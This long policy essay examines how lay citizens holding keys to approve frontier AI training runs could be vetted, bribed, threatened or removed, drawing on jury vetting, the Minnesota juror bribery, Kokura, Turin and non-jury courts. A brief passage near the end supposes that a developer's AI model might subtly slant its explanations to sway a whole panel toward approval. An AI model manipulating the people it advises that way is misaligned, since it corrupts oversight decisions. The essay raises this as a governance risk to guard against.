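In the United States, an applicant for a Top Secret clearance fills in a long form about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the records and interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the findings under the 13 headings listed in Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*. They include allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol and personal conduct. The adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

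Vetting people for secret work takes a long time. The trade site ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026 that a defence contractor's first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says that vetting for high-risk posts across the government took 148 days in early 2026, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, against a target of 75. Congress's auditors at the GAO have warned that the government's data on clearance times are unreliable. A citizen serving for one year could spend most of the term waiting for clearance unless the vetting began well beforehand.

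Agencies often let people start work after a quicker preliminary check, but such checks can miss things that applicants hide. A 2017 letter from the Defense Security Service, published by House Oversight Democrats, describes 486 contractors who sought interim clearance and were eventually turned down by the Defense Department. The department had given interim clearance to 165 of them, including 151 who got it only because they had hidden something relevant. Since the letter's figures cover only people who eventually failed, they can't be used to estimate how often quick checks go wrong in general.

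American agencies now run automated record checks on cleared people for as long as they stay in their posts. An agency could therefore reopen a keyholder's case at any time, including the week before a controversial vote.

### Who would drop out

Nobody publishes a reliable refusal rate for security clearances. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* reports that the Defense Department's main clearance office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2 per cent. Many of those cases were not clearance applications. According to ClearanceJobs, the department averaged roughly 5,657 denials and revocations a year from 2016 to 2019, but even that would be under 1 per cent of the 2021 caseload. Intelligence agencies can be much stricter. The CIA refused 8.5 per cent of new applicants in fiscal 2015, while the FBI refused 0.1 per cent, partly because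 it drops unsuitable people before they reach the clearance stage.

A keyholder lottery would probably have a higher rate of clearance denials than the Defense Department does. The department's applicants usually have an employer who wants them cleared, and people who expect to be denied have little reason to apply. A lottery would also select people who would never have sought a clearance.

Finances were the most common ground for refusal in 2017. Of the 486 refusals, 378 cited finances, 102 personal conduct, 66 drug use, 63 criminal conduct and 33 foreign influence, with some citing several grounds. Debt is a sensible concern, since a person who can't pay the rent may be easier to bribe. But refusing people because of debt would also exclude many who have simply been poor or unlucky.

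Foreign influence accounted for few of those refusals, but Henderson (2019), a clearance consultant, notes that the criterion particularly affects naturalised citizens, the children of immigrants, and people with foreign spouses. Norway provides better evidence of how vetting for foreign ties can go wrong. Its parliament elects the EOS Committee, a small body that oversees the intelligence services and the offices that grant clearances. The committee's *Special report to the Storting on differing practices in security clearance cases* (2019) examined 19 applicants who held both Norwegian and another citizenship. Eight had failed to get a clearance, and the clearance office had not interviewed any of them. Other applicants with comparable ties to the same country had passed. Norway's security authority admitted that the differences were unwarranted. The committee chose these cases to compare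 similar applicants, so eight in 19 should not be read as the overall refusal rate.

Vetting could have a fairly small effect on a panel's make-up. Suppose 30 per cent of the volunteers have an immigrant background, and the agency rejects a quarter of them but only 5 per cent of everyone else. Their share of the pool falls to about 25 per cent, so they lose roughly one seat on a panel of 25. A quota could restore that seat, but the person who filled it would still be someone whose foreign ties the agency found acceptable.

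A quota would help less with attitudes. Members of Germany's food assembly already trusted other people far more than the public did. Vetting would probably make a panel even more trusting, because people who distrust the security services are the least likely to hand them their bank records and a list of their friends. Some of the most suspicious candidates would drop out before anyone rejected them, leaving fewer such people on a panel meant to catch abuses by the state.

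### Jurors who see secrets

American courts show classified evidence to randomly chosen jurors without vetting them. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, court clerks and defence lawyers generally need a clearance to see such evidence, but federal judges and jurors do not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024). The judge may simply warn jurors not to repeat what they learn.

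The courts protect secrets by controlling what reaches the jury. Before the trial, the judge reviews the classified material in private. The government can ask to replace a document with a summary or an admission of the facts it would prove. The judge must agree if the substitute leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If it does not, and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge must normally dismiss the charges.

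Jurors sometimes see or hear the original secret material. Robert Timothy Reagan's guide for judges, *Keeping Government Secrets* (2013), describes an espionage trial in which jurors listened to secret recordings through headphones so that the public could not hear them. In another case, prosecutors wanted jurors to read classified documents while witnesses spoke in code, referring to people as X and Y and to countries as A and B. The judge refused to allow this on a large scale because it would have harmed both the defence and the right to a public trial.

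This is a useful precedent, but a juror sees a few selected documents for one trial. A keyholder might read about many projects over a year, and would be a more valuable target for a foreign spy. An American appeal court decided that a 1977 dispute between two defence contractors involved too much classified material for a jury.

The 1980 law's approach to missing evidence would work well for a compute key. A developer or ministry that refused to show the panel an important document, or a fair substitute, would not get its permit. The panel would need a judge to compare the substitute with the original, and officials would have to accept that they could lose a training run by keeping a secret.

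### The ABC trial

Britain, by contrast, vetted jurors in secret, and the public learned of it by accident. In 1978 two journalists, Crispin Aubrey and Duncan Campbell, and a former soldier, John Berry, stood trial under the Official Secrets Act over an interview about signals intelligence. During the case, which the press called the ABC trial after the defendants' initials, the defence discovered that the authorities had checked the potential jurors. The foreman was still a former member of the SAS, an elite army regiment. After a television guest revealed this, the judge discharged the jury and the trial began again.

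The government had used written guidelines for such checks since 1975, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1978), and published them in October 1978. The guidelines allowed prosecutors to look for jurors with "extreme political beliefs". When an MP asked which organisations that phrase covered, the attorney general declined to say.

His successor tightened the rules two years later. Police could search Special Branch files, which covered political extremism and subversion, only with the attorney general's personal permission (Hansard 1980). In the first year there were two requests, both in terrorism cases, and the attorney general granted both (Hansard 1981).

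The current rules, in the Attorney General's Office's *Jury vetting* (2012), start from the principle that juries should be random. They allow extra checks in two kinds of case: those where the court will hear national security evidence in private, and security or terrorism cases where a juror's extreme beliefs could prevent a fair trial. The checks cover police and Security Service records, but don't include interviews with neighbours or a review of the juror's finances. To exclude a juror, prosecutors need strong reason to think the person is a security risk, open to improper approaches or too biased.

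This kind of check suits a citizen panel much better than a full clearance, because it covers a few narrow questions and most people would pass. Its weakness is that the government controls the whole process. The attorney general is a minister, and prosecutors can exclude a juror without giving a reason in court, while defendants lost the equivalent right in 1988. The prosecution service keeps a record of exclusions, but only so that the attorney general can monitor them. A keyholder scheme would need to publish how many people it excludes and give the final decision to someone outside the government.

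### Norway's cleared outsiders

The EOS Committee shows what people from outside the intelligence services can do once they have clearance. Its seven members work about one day a week, with help from a permanent staff, and nobody who has worked for the services may join. Members can search the services' computer systems without the services learning what they searched for. In November 2025 the committee told parliament that the foreign intelligence service had unlawfully stored the content of communications, according to its *Annual report for 2025* (2026).

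They are not ordinary citizens, however. Parliament elects them, five of the seven had political careers, and the chair and deputy chair are both former defence ministers. All need the highest level of clearance, although part of their job is to criticise the offices that grant clearances. They cannot order a service to do anything. The services also decide which facts are classified and see the relevant passages of each report before parliament does. A citizen panel with a key would have a power that the committee lacks, but under the same secrecy rules it might be unable to tell the public why it had refused a permit.

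Some countries let certain officials handle secrets without vetting. Norway's Security Act, in the translation on the Cyber Policy Portal, exempts members of parliament, ministers and Supreme Court judges from its chapter on clearances, and the United States makes a similar exception for federal judges. These countries seem to accept that the executive should not decide who may sit in parliament or on the highest courts, and a legislature could exempt keyholders for the same reason. But politicians and judges have usually faced scrutiny from voters, journalists or a confirmation hearing, which a newly drawn citizen has not.

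### When a government takes a clearance away

A keyholder who lost a clearance in the United States could expect little help from the courts. The Navy refused Thomas Egan a clearance and removed him from his job at a submarine base. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the refusal, though it could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures. Courts have since treated most clearance decisions as a matter for the executive branch.

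Applicants who are refused clearance can appeal. Defense Department appeal decisions published in 2021 upheld 335 refusals and granted clearance in 127 cases, or 27 per cent, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022). This fairly high success rate suggests that first decisions are often wrong. But the appeal body belongs to the same department, so it offers little reassurance to someone refused clearance for obstructing that department's leaders.

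This worry became real in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop during the 2020 campaign. In March he withdrew access to classified information from opponents including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Letitia James. He also issued orders against law firms that had represented his adversaries, which included suspending their employees' clearances. Federal judges struck down the orders against four firms.

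Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, was on the March list and sued. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation of his clearance, finding that the government had probably punished him for representing his clients. Agencies could still revoke his clearance for other reasons through their normal process. District judges made these decisions, and *Egan* gives any government a strong argument on appeal.

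Even a victory like this would come too late for a keyholder. Zaid waited nine months for his order, and a three-month compute licence would have come up for renewal three times in that period. A president who had learned from the case would also avoid naming enemies in a public memorandum, and would instead let an adjudicator revoke their clearances over something like an unpaid debt.

### Fitting a check around a lottery

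One option is to vet all the volunteers and then draw the panel from those who pass. The agency would not know who would get a seat, so it would have to reject many people to influence the panel. In the earlier example, a random panel had about a 15 per cent chance of approving a permit that 40 per cent of the public would sign. If 250 people volunteer and the agency rejects 30 who are likely to refuse, that chance rises to about 32 per cent. But an honest agency that rejects 5 per cent of people on average would reject 30 or more out of 250 less than once in 10,000 times, so the manipulation would stand out.

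The vetting agency would have to investigate ten people for every seat, and it would end up with private details about hundreds of people who will never hold a key. Background checks are also a good way for it to find out who is likely to refuse.

Vetting only the 25 people drawn would cost much less but would make bias harder to detect. If the agency removed three people who would have refused approval and the operator drew replacements at random, the chance of approval would double to about 30 per cent. But an honest agency with a 5 per cent rejection rate would also reject three or more members of a 25-person panel about one time in eight. Publishing the rejection rate would reveal a pattern over many panels, but not the rigging of one panel in a crucial year. Observers would also need to know the rejection rate for random citizens under honest vetting, and no such figure exists. A trial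 could provide one by vetting a few hundred volunteers before anyone held real keys.

An independent tribunal could hear appeals and keep members in their seats until it ruled. This would remove most of the benefit of a last-minute accusation, but a real foreign agent could go on voting for months. The tribunal could cut off the member's access to secret files in the meantime. The tribunal's judges would have to be exempt from clearance, or the agency could veto the people who review its decisions. Rejected members may never see the evidence against them if it comes from a secret source.

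The remaining option is to give keyholders only material that needs no clearance, such as cryptographic proofs of what a chip has computed and summaries of everything else. The agency then has no say over membership, and the panel can explain its decisions in public. But the keyholders lose the chance to notice something in the original that the summary's author left out. They would depend heavily on that author, even if a judge compared the summary with the original.

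For most permits, proofs and summaries seem better, along with a British-style records check on narrow grounds and a tribunal that has the final say. If the decision on a run depended on evidence that nobody could summarise, a cleared committee like Norway's could read the file and advise the panel. A foreign agent with a clean record would pass the check. With one vote in 25 and no access to the original documents, the agent could do limited harm, but could still tell their government how the other 24 members were likely to vote.

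## How could keyholders be bribed or threatened, and what protects them?

A keyholder who passes every background check can still be offered a bribe or threatened later. Criminals and foreign agents would usually find a citizen easier to pressure than a minister or a security chief, who has guards and colleagues trained to deal with threats. A citizen has a home address their neighbours know and perhaps children at a local school, and a bribe could be many times their income. Their employer may also do business with the company that wants the permit.

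Staff of civil-society groups share these weaknesses, and an attacker can also reach them through the organisation. A large donor might threaten to stop giving, or a government might question the group's charitable status, and the director would then pressure whoever holds the key. President Trump's orders against law firms put pressure on lawyers in a similar way. A group can hire lawyers, publicise a threat and give the key to someone else. But an attacker who controls the director may not need to control anyone else, a risk that citizen panels avoid because they have no director.

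Officials can be pressured through their careers, pensions and superiors. Tucker's *New grand jury subpoenas being sent in investigation targeting Trump-Russia probe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Justice Department was summoning former officials before a Florida grand jury to investigate an alleged intelligence-community conspiracy against Trump. ABC News' *FBI employees in Trump Mar-a-Lago case seek clarity on subpoenas* (2026) adds that those summoned included former FBI employees who had investigated Trump's handling of classified documents. A serving official who saw this might hesitate to refuse a president. A citizen keyholder with a few months left to serve has no promotion to lose. Officials may have bodyguards, but they offer little protection if they work for the person making the threat.

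### A bag of cash in Minnesota

In 2024 seven people stood trial in Minnesota for stealing from a child nutrition programme, as part of a larger fraud linked to the non-profit Feeding Our Future. Shortly after jury selection, some of the defendants and their associates picked out one juror. They researched her online, watched her home and tracked her movements, according to the IRS's *Man sentenced to 120 months' imprisonment for role in bribing a juror* (2026). During closing arguments, one of them left a gift bag containing $120,000 at her house, with a promise of more if she voted to acquit.

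The juror, who was 23, called the police. The judge replaced her with an alternate, and the jury convicted five of the seven defendants (MPR News, 2024). All five plotters pleaded guilty to the bribery and received sentences of four to ten years (MPR News, *Final defendant sentenced in Feeding Our Future jury bribery plot*, 2026). One of them, Said Farah, got six and a half years for the bribe, although the jury had acquitted him of fraud.

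This is encouraging, but a juror who kept the money would have told nobody, so we can't tell much from this case about how often people accept bribes. The plotters had raised $200,000 for one juror, of which the courier kept $80,000. At $200,000 each, bribing nine panel members would cost $1.8 million, which is very little for a company that can afford a frontier cluster.

The risk of exposure is probably a better protection against bribery than the price of the bribes. If one person in five would report a bribe, an attacker who approaches nine people has an 87 per cent chance of being reported by at least one of them. With four approaches, the chance is 59 per cent.

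The honest juror lost her seat, however. If a citizen panel had the same rule, an attacker could get rid of a stubborn member by making an obvious offer and waiting for the report. A keyholder who reports an approach should be able to stay unless a judge finds that they can no longer decide fairly.

### Two lay judges in Kokura

Threats can cost even less than bribes. In May 2016 a senior member of the Kudo-kai, a Japanese crime syndicate, went on trial in Kokura for attempted murder before a court that included six lay judges. Two men, one of them a former gangster, approached two of the lay judges on a street near the court and said things like "We remember your faces" and "Thank you in advance", according to The Japan Times (2016).

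Because of two short conversations, the court cancelled the ruling it had planned for that month and excused four of the six lay judges at their request. In July it gave the case to professional judges alone, because it thought the syndicate might harm the lay judges if they continued. Some states have gone further and replaced juries for whole classes of crime because of intimidation.

The law allowed up to two years in prison or a fine of ¥200,000 for intimidating lay judges, according to The Japan Times' *Two men indicted for allegedly intimidating lay judges in yakuza trial* (2016). The two men indicted received suspended prison sentences, one of nine months and the other of a year, The Japan Times (2017) reported.

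### The jury that Turin could not find

The Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing terrorist group, tried to stop a court from reaching any decision. 46 people, including the group's founders, went on trial in Turin in May 1976. The defendants denied the court's authority and threatened to kill any lawyer who defended them. According to Hof's *Der Prozess gegen den „historischen Kern" der Brigate Rosse in Turin*, the group killed Genoa's chief prosecutor in June, and the court, unable to find enough lawyers or the six lay judges it needed, postponed the trial until May 1977.

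Five days before the trial's new date, gunmen shot Fulvio Croce, the 76-year-old head of Turin's bar association. Only four citizens agreed to serve, and many others called in sick to avoid it. The presiding judge postponed the trial indefinitely and called this a "defeat of the State". *Modifica della competenza della Corte d'assise* (Crollalanza, Abbadessa and colleagues, 1977), a bill that would have left such trials to professional judges, quoted the phrase.

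The government kept the lay judges but made them easier to replace. A decree of February 1978 increased the number of people called to serve, let the court use substitutes for those who stayed away, and raised the lay judges' pay. Trade unions and the Communist Party also campaigned for the trial and collected more than 150,000 signatures. By then the murder of a well-known Turin journalist had helped turn public opinion against the terrorists.

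In March 1978, 14 citizens agreed to serve as lay judges in the Red Brigades trial. Papa (2017), in *Il processo alle Brigate Rosse*, counts 134 lay judges who had dropped out before the court could form. Among those who accepted was Adelaide Aglietta, the secretary of Italy's Radical Party (Rissone 2013). Soon after the trial resumed, the Red Brigades kidnapped the politician Aldo Moro and killed his escort, but the trial continued. In June, after more than 100 hours of deliberation, the court convicted 29 defendants and acquitted 16. The acquittals suggest that fear did not make the court simply side with the state.

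It is hard to tell which of the changes made the difference, because they came at about the same time. The resulting group is also less representative, because people who accept after so many others have refused are likely to be unusually brave or unusually political, as a party leader is.

An earlier decree, from April 1977, may offer a more useful lesson. Italian law limited how long defendants could be held before a verdict, so the Red Brigades could have won their release by frightening away enough lay judges. The decree let courts extend the limit when a trial stalled for lack of lay judges or lawyers. The restricted mode proposed for AI chips could similarly reduce what an attacker gains by blocking a permit, if it kept essential services running.

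### When nine of twelve must sign

Suppose twelve citizens share one key and nine of them must vote to sign. An attacker would have to bribe or threaten nine members to force through a run that every honest member would refuse. Blocking a run that every honest member would approve takes only four, because the other eight are one vote short.

If the attacker has an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing each member, the chance of capturing exactly j of them is C(12, j) × 0.3^j × 0.7^(12−j), where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from twelve. Adding these chances for j from nine to twelve gives about a 0.2 per cent chance of forcing approval, and adding them for j from four to twelve gives about a 51 per cent chance of blocking it. The table shows how these chances change with the voting rule.

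| Votes needed to sign | Chance of forcing approval | Chance of blocking approval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 3.9% | 12% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.2% | 51% |
| 10 of 12 | 0.02% | 75% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.00005% | 99% |

Requiring nine votes instead of seven lowers the risk of a forced approval by 3.7 percentage points but raises the risk of a blocked run by 39 points. If attackers are equally likely to try forcing a run or blocking one, nine is the better rule only when a forced run does more than about 11 times as much harm as a blocked one. That is probably true of a training run that could help someone seize a country.

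Blocking is the greater danger when keyholders must sign to keep essential services running or to approve a protective measure, such as a fix for a security hole in the chips. A panel could therefore require nine votes for a new training run but only seven for a security fix, provided an independent reviewer checked that the fix did nothing else.

Repeated blocking could also give a government a reason to take away the panel's key. After Kokura, it might say that citizens under threat can't do the job. A plotter inside that government might then find it easier to block permits until the panel lost its key than to capture nine people.

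The 0.2 per cent figure is optimistic because it holds only if every honest member refuses the dangerous run. If each honest member had a 40 per cent chance of signing it, the panel would approve it 1.5 per cent of the time even without an attacker. If an attacker also had a 30 per cent chance of capturing each member, the panel would approve it about 19 per cent of the time.

Keyholders are also unlikely to be captured independently of one another. In Kokura, four lay judges asked to leave after the men approached two. Suppose the list of members leaks one time in four, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of capturing each person if it leaks and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each person's average chance of being captured is still 30 per cent, but the chance of forcing approval rises to about 24 per cent, while the chance of blocking falls to about 27 per cent. On these figures,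 keeping the list secret matters much more than adding a vote or two to the threshold.

### Hiding the names

In August 2023 a grand jury in Fulton County, Georgia, indicted Trump and 18 others over their efforts to overturn the 2020 election. Georgia, unlike most states, requires indictments to name the grand jurors. Within days people had posted some of the jurors' photographs and possible addresses online, and the sheriff was investigating threats, according to The New York Times' *Officials investigate threats against Trump grand jurors in Georgia* (2023). CNN's *Purported names, photos and addresses of Fulton County grand jurors circulate online* found that users were also posting the profiles of people who merely shared a juror's name.

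The grand jury had already voted, so these threats could not change its decision, but they could frighten future jurors. The district attorney, who had also received threats and had her personal information posted online (Michigan Public, 2023), asked a judge to keep the trial jurors' identities secret. A state legislator introduced a bill to remove grand jurors' names from indictments (Georgia House of Representatives, *Rep. Dar’shun Kendrick Introduces Legislation Relating to Indictments by Grand Jury*).

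American federal courts have used fully anonymous juries since 1977. *A Jury of Your [Redacted]* (Mangat, 2018) shows that "anonymous" covers many different arrangements. Some courts hide only names, and only from the public. One court hid the jurors' names, addresses and workplaces, and their spouses' names and workplaces, from both the public and the defendant. The difference mattered in Minnesota, where the public knew the juror only as Juror 52 but the plotters knew who she was and where she lived.

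The operator of a compute key would have to hide the keyholders' names from both the developer and the government. In 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed the names, duties and home addresses of thousands of people who had worked on the 2020 election in Fulton County. A judge nominated by Trump blocked the subpoena in July and called its breadth "staggering" (Groves, 2026, *Trump-nominated judge halts DOJ demand for identities of 2020 election workers*). Another judge might have allowed it, so a keyholder list would be safer with a court or other independent body that had a legal duty to refuse such requests.

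Anonymous jurors can still be afraid. King (1996), in *Nameless Justice*, cites a survey of 26 anonymous jurors from a 1993 trial of Detroit police officers, seven of whom had worried about their safety. King thinks jurors' fears often exceed the real danger, but she gives examples of threats after verdicts. After the trial of Dan White, who had killed San Francisco's mayor, jurors received death threats and one slept with an axe. She still favours routine anonymity in cities, but doubts it would work in small communities, where a few personal details can identify someone.

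Secrecy also makes a panel harder to trust. If members are identified only by number, outsiders cannot check that they are real people, that none works for the developer, or that none has suddenly become rich. A government that controlled the list could fill the panel with its own supporters and claim that it hid their names for their safety.

Anonymity may also affect the decisions. Mangat cites an experiment in which anonymous mock jurors returned about 15 per cent more guilty verdicts than others. They may have felt less accountable, or they may have assumed that a defendant whose jurors needed protection must be dangerous. It is unclear from either explanation whether an anonymous panel would refuse more permits or fewer.

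Mangat would require anonymous juries to give reasons for their verdicts. King would make anonymity routine, so that jurors cannot infer anything from it about a particular defendant. Both ideas suit a citizen panel. The panel could publish its reasons without names, while a court kept the list of members and checked their finances for some years after they left. Publishing the names later would allow more scrutiny but also revenge, so it should probably require each member's consent.

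### Late draws, hotels and guards

If nobody knows who will decide until shortly before the vote, an attacker has to bribe or threaten many more people. Suppose 200 trained citizens form a standing pool, and a public lottery picks twelve of them by number on the morning of each decision. If the panel were fixed and approval needed nine votes, an attacker could block a permit by capturing four known members. With the late draw, the attacker would have to capture about 60 of the 200 to block a permit half the time, and about 140 to force approval half the time. Short terms would also help, since an attacker would have less time to use each captured member.

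But the operator would have to train all 200 people and keep a longer list secret. Members drawn that morning would also have little time to study the request, unless everyone in the pool read it beforehand, which would expose trade secrets to many more people.

The twelve could then stay in a guarded hotel until they voted, which courts call sequestration. Paula Hannaford-Agor, director of the Center for Jury Studies, told WAER (2023) that courts have mainly relied on sequestration and sealed names to protect jurors in high-profile cases. After the Georgia threats, she warned that these might not be enough. Isolating jurors does not protect their families or stop revenge afterwards. Isolation would also be intolerable for a year-long term, though a few days for each major decision seems bearable with proper pay.

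Police protection has a mixed record. In Turin, plain-clothes officers followed about 30 metres behind the defence lawyers' cars. Papa, one of the lawyers, thought this could make him bait for an attacker. Moro's guards died without preventing his kidnapping. Guards can still deter less determined attackers, but twelve citizens with police outside their homes would not stay anonymous for long. The police would also learn where every keyholder lived, which is a serious drawback if the threat comes from the government.

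### Secret votes

An attacker who buys a vote wants proof that the member cast it as agreed. If each member signs with a personal key and anyone can check the signatures, the member's signature is that proof. The panel could instead vote in a closed room, without phones, and use equipment that produces one joint signature when at least nine members agree. Outsiders would learn that at least nine people had approved but could not tell which.

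Secret voting gives less protection against attackers who want to block a permit. Absence counts as a refusal, so a bribed or frightened member can prove they refused by staying home. The operator could reduce this problem by calling a substitute for anyone who failed to appear. If a permit failed, attackers would still be unable to tell which of the members present had refused it, provided the panel did not publish the vote count.

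Secret voting seems right for a panel of private citizens, who have no voters to answer to. It would protect honest members from attackers, though it would also hide dishonest members' votes from the public. The public can still judge the panel's published reasons.

### Punishing the people who help

Severe punishment may do little to stop the person behind a plot. The lead defendant in Minnesota received ten years for the bribery, to be served after a 28-year sentence for fraud. Someone who already expects decades in prison may think a bribe is worth the extra risk. Someone who succeeds in taking over a country can also expect to control its prosecutors.

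Threats of punishment probably work better on the helpers a plotter needs. Two of the five people in the Minnesota plot were not on trial for the fraud, and they received sentences of four years and nearly five. The courier turned herself in after the plot became public, and her lawyer said prosecutors would not otherwise have known its details. A keyholder law could offer much lighter sentences to helpers who come forward before a vote.

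Police and courts also have to take threats seriously when they first hear of them. Croce had reported the Red Brigades defendants for threatening the lawyers in Turin. On 4 April 1977 a court in Bologna acquitted the defendants, ruling that the threats were minor and that he had filed the wrong kind of complaint. The Red Brigades killed him 24 days later.

### If AI does the research

None of these attackers needed AI. The Minnesota plotters researched one juror online and followed her themselves. Doing the same for a whole panel would have taken far more work. AI systems could make the online research much easier, which would weaken the advantage of a late draw from a large pool. Somebody would still have to deliver the money or make the threat, so the risk of exposure would remain.

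Persuasion may be harder to guard against because much of it is legal. Citizens asked to approve a technical request would probably ask an AI assistant for help. If all twelve used the developer's model and its explanations subtly favoured approval, it could sway the whole panel at once. Members could compare answers from rival companies' models, but those companies may also want permits to be easy to get.

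## What happens when a state finds lay decision-makers unsafe or inconvenient?

Northern Ireland, the Republic of Ireland, England and Hong Kong have all held trials without juries, and in each place danger to jurors was among the official reasons. In 2026 British ministers also tried to cut jury trials in England and Wales because of a backlog of cases. None of these governments needed the consent of jurors, who serve for only one case. Lay keyholders would be just as easy to remove unless the law or the chips protected them.

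### Northern Ireland's temporary courts

In 1972, the deadliest year of the conflict in Northern Ireland, the British government asked a commission under Lord Diplock, a senior judge, how to deal with suspected terrorists other than by detaining them without trial. The commission had clear evidence that paramilitary groups were threatening witnesses. It had less evidence of threats to jurors, and it accepted that the jury system had not yet broken down, but it wanted to act before that happened. It also feared that juries, which were mostly Protestant, would acquit loyalist gunmen regardless of the evidence.

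Parliament followed the Diplock Commission's advice in 1973. A single judge without a jury tried "scheduled" offences such as murder and bombing, though the attorney general could send some cases back to a jury. These Diplock courts heard up to 329 cases a year in the mid-1980s and about 60 a year by the mid-2000s.

Judges had to explain convictions in writing, which juries never do, and anyone convicted could appeal without asking permission. Defenders of the courts could fairly say that these rules made mistakes easier to find. Critics answered that a judge who rules a confession inadmissible still knows about it when reaching a verdict, and that years of similar cases can harden a judge against defendants. In 1983 a judge convicted dozens of people largely on the word of one informer, Christopher Black. The appeal court quashed 18 of the convictions, but not until 1986.

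Juries have been the default again in Northern Ireland since 2007, but the chief prosecutor can still order a trial without one. To do so, the prosecutor must certify that the case has a suspected link to a banned organisation or to religious or political hostility, and that there is a risk a jury trial would impair justice. Defendants can challenge the certificate only for dishonesty, bad faith or some other exceptional reason. In most recent years, these trials have made up less than 2 per cent of Crown Court cases.

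The 2007 power lapses every two years unless Parliament extends it, and by 2023 Parliament had done so eight times. If there had been even a 20 per cent chance of refusal each time, the chance of eight straight extensions would have been only about one in six. Ministers say paramilitaries still intimidate people in some districts, so the renewals may have been justified. But the expiry date hasn't ended the exception, so an expiry date can't be relied on to restore a suspended lay key.

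### Ireland's court for gangs

Ireland's constitution guarantees a jury for serious crimes but allows special courts when the ordinary ones cannot secure justice and public order. The government set up the present Special Criminal Court in May 1972, mainly to try suspected members of the IRA. Three judges hear its cases without a jury. The court continues until the government or the lower house of parliament ends it.

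The work of Ireland's non-jury Special Criminal Court gradually moved from paramilitaries to drug gangs. A 2009 law sent several organised-crime offences to the court by default, and parliament has to renew that provision every year. The state argues that gangs in a small country can find and frighten jurors. The judges do sometimes acquit, as in 2023, when they cleared Gerard Hutch of a murder at a Dublin hotel.

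Critics reply that anonymity and police protection could make juries safe enough. They also object that the chief prosecutor can send other cases to the court without giving reasons. In 2001 the UN Human Rights Committee found that this practice had violated one defendant's right to equal treatment. In 2023 a government review recommended that Ireland repeal the emergency law behind the court, but most of its members wanted a permanent non-jury court to replace the existing one.

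### The Heathrow robbery

England has used its exception far less. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a judge can order a trial without a jury if there is evidence of a real and present danger of jury tampering. The judge must also find tampering so likely, even with police protection and other reasonable steps, that justice requires the order.

The first such trial concerned a 2004 robbery at a Heathrow warehouse. Three jury trials had failed to settle the case, and the last collapsed in 2008 amid evidence of jury tampering. One judge thought the police could protect another jury. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2009, because guarding jurors for months would take many officers and still leave the jurors' families exposed. A judge sitting alone convicted John Twomey and three other men in 2010.

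Prosecutors had shown judges evidence of the tampering but withheld it from the defendants, who could not answer it. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about this in 2013, noting that a fair trial does not require a jury. But England's Court of Appeal enforced the limits of the law in another case in 2010, overturning an order for a judge-only trial because the trial would be short enough for police to protect a jury.

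### Hong Kong's certificates

Under the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in June 2020, the justice secretary, a member of the government, can issue a certificate replacing the jury with three judges. The grounds include the safety of jurors and their families, the protection of state secrets and the involvement of "foreign factors". Of these, only safety has much to do with whether jurors can decide freely.

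The first defendant under the law, Tong Ying-kit, had ridden a motorcycle into police officers while flying a protest flag. He challenged the certificate, and the Court of Appeal held that courts could review it only on narrow grounds, such as bad faith. Three judges convicted him in July 2021 and sentenced him to nine years in prison.

In the largest case, prosecutors charged 47 people over an unofficial primary election that the democratic opposition held. Thirty-one pleaded guilty. In 2024 the judges convicted 14 of the other 16 and acquitted two. In December 2025 three judges also convicted the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai.

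Officials point out that Hong Kong has long tried many serious crimes without juries, and that the judges publish detailed reasons. Critics note that the city's chief executive chooses which judges may hear national security cases, so the government influences who decides as well as whether a jury sits. In August 2024, a jury acquitted six of the seven defendants in a bomb-plot case brought under an older anti-terrorism law. The verdicts suggest why a government might prefer to avoid a jury, although the evidence was different and they do not prove that a jury would have acquitted the politicians.

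Hong Kong's law is the model to avoid for a compute key, because "state secrets" and "foreign factors" would cover almost any military training run and quite a few commercial ones.

### Cutting juries to save time

The recent plans in England and Wales were a response to court backlogs and had little to do with intimidation. In October 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* put the number of cases waiting in the Crown Court at nearly 81,000, a record, with almost a third of them at least a year old. *Court reform and the future of jury trials* (Anderson, 2026) puts the backlog at about twice its pre-pandemic level.

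David Lammy, then justice secretary, wanted judges to try many mid-level crimes without juries. The February 2026 bill, summarised in the Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), covered "either-way" offences, which either magistrates or the Crown Court can hear. A judge alone would have tried those that reached the Crown Court and were likely to bring a sentence of three years or less. Brian Leveson, the retired judge whose review preceded the bill, had recommended a judge sitting with two magistrates, according to the legal charity JUSTICE. Most magistrates are volunteers without legal training, so his version would have kept some lay people in the decision.

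Ministers relied on evidence that trials are faster when judges sit alone. Hansard (2026) records a minister citing a former Lord Chief Justice, who expected an enormous time saving, and Ontario's attorney general, who said judge-only trials were faster there. In the same debates, the opposition's Kieran Mullan, quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 5*, said the government claimed it would cut Crown Court demand by almost 20 per cent, and he questioned giving up an old right for efficiency.

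The opposition was unusually well organised. New Law Journal's *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials* (2026) reports that 3,236 people, including a former director of public prosecutions and 22 retired judges, signed a letter against the plans. The bill passed its first major vote in March by 304 to 203, but ten Labour MPs rebelled and 90 did not vote.

Parliament's Justice Committee wanted firmer evidence that the plan would save time and warned that ending defendants' right to choose a jury could increase mistrust among Black people. In 2022, 26 per cent of Black defendants chose Crown Court trial, compared with 15 per cent of white defendants, according to the Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations* (2026).

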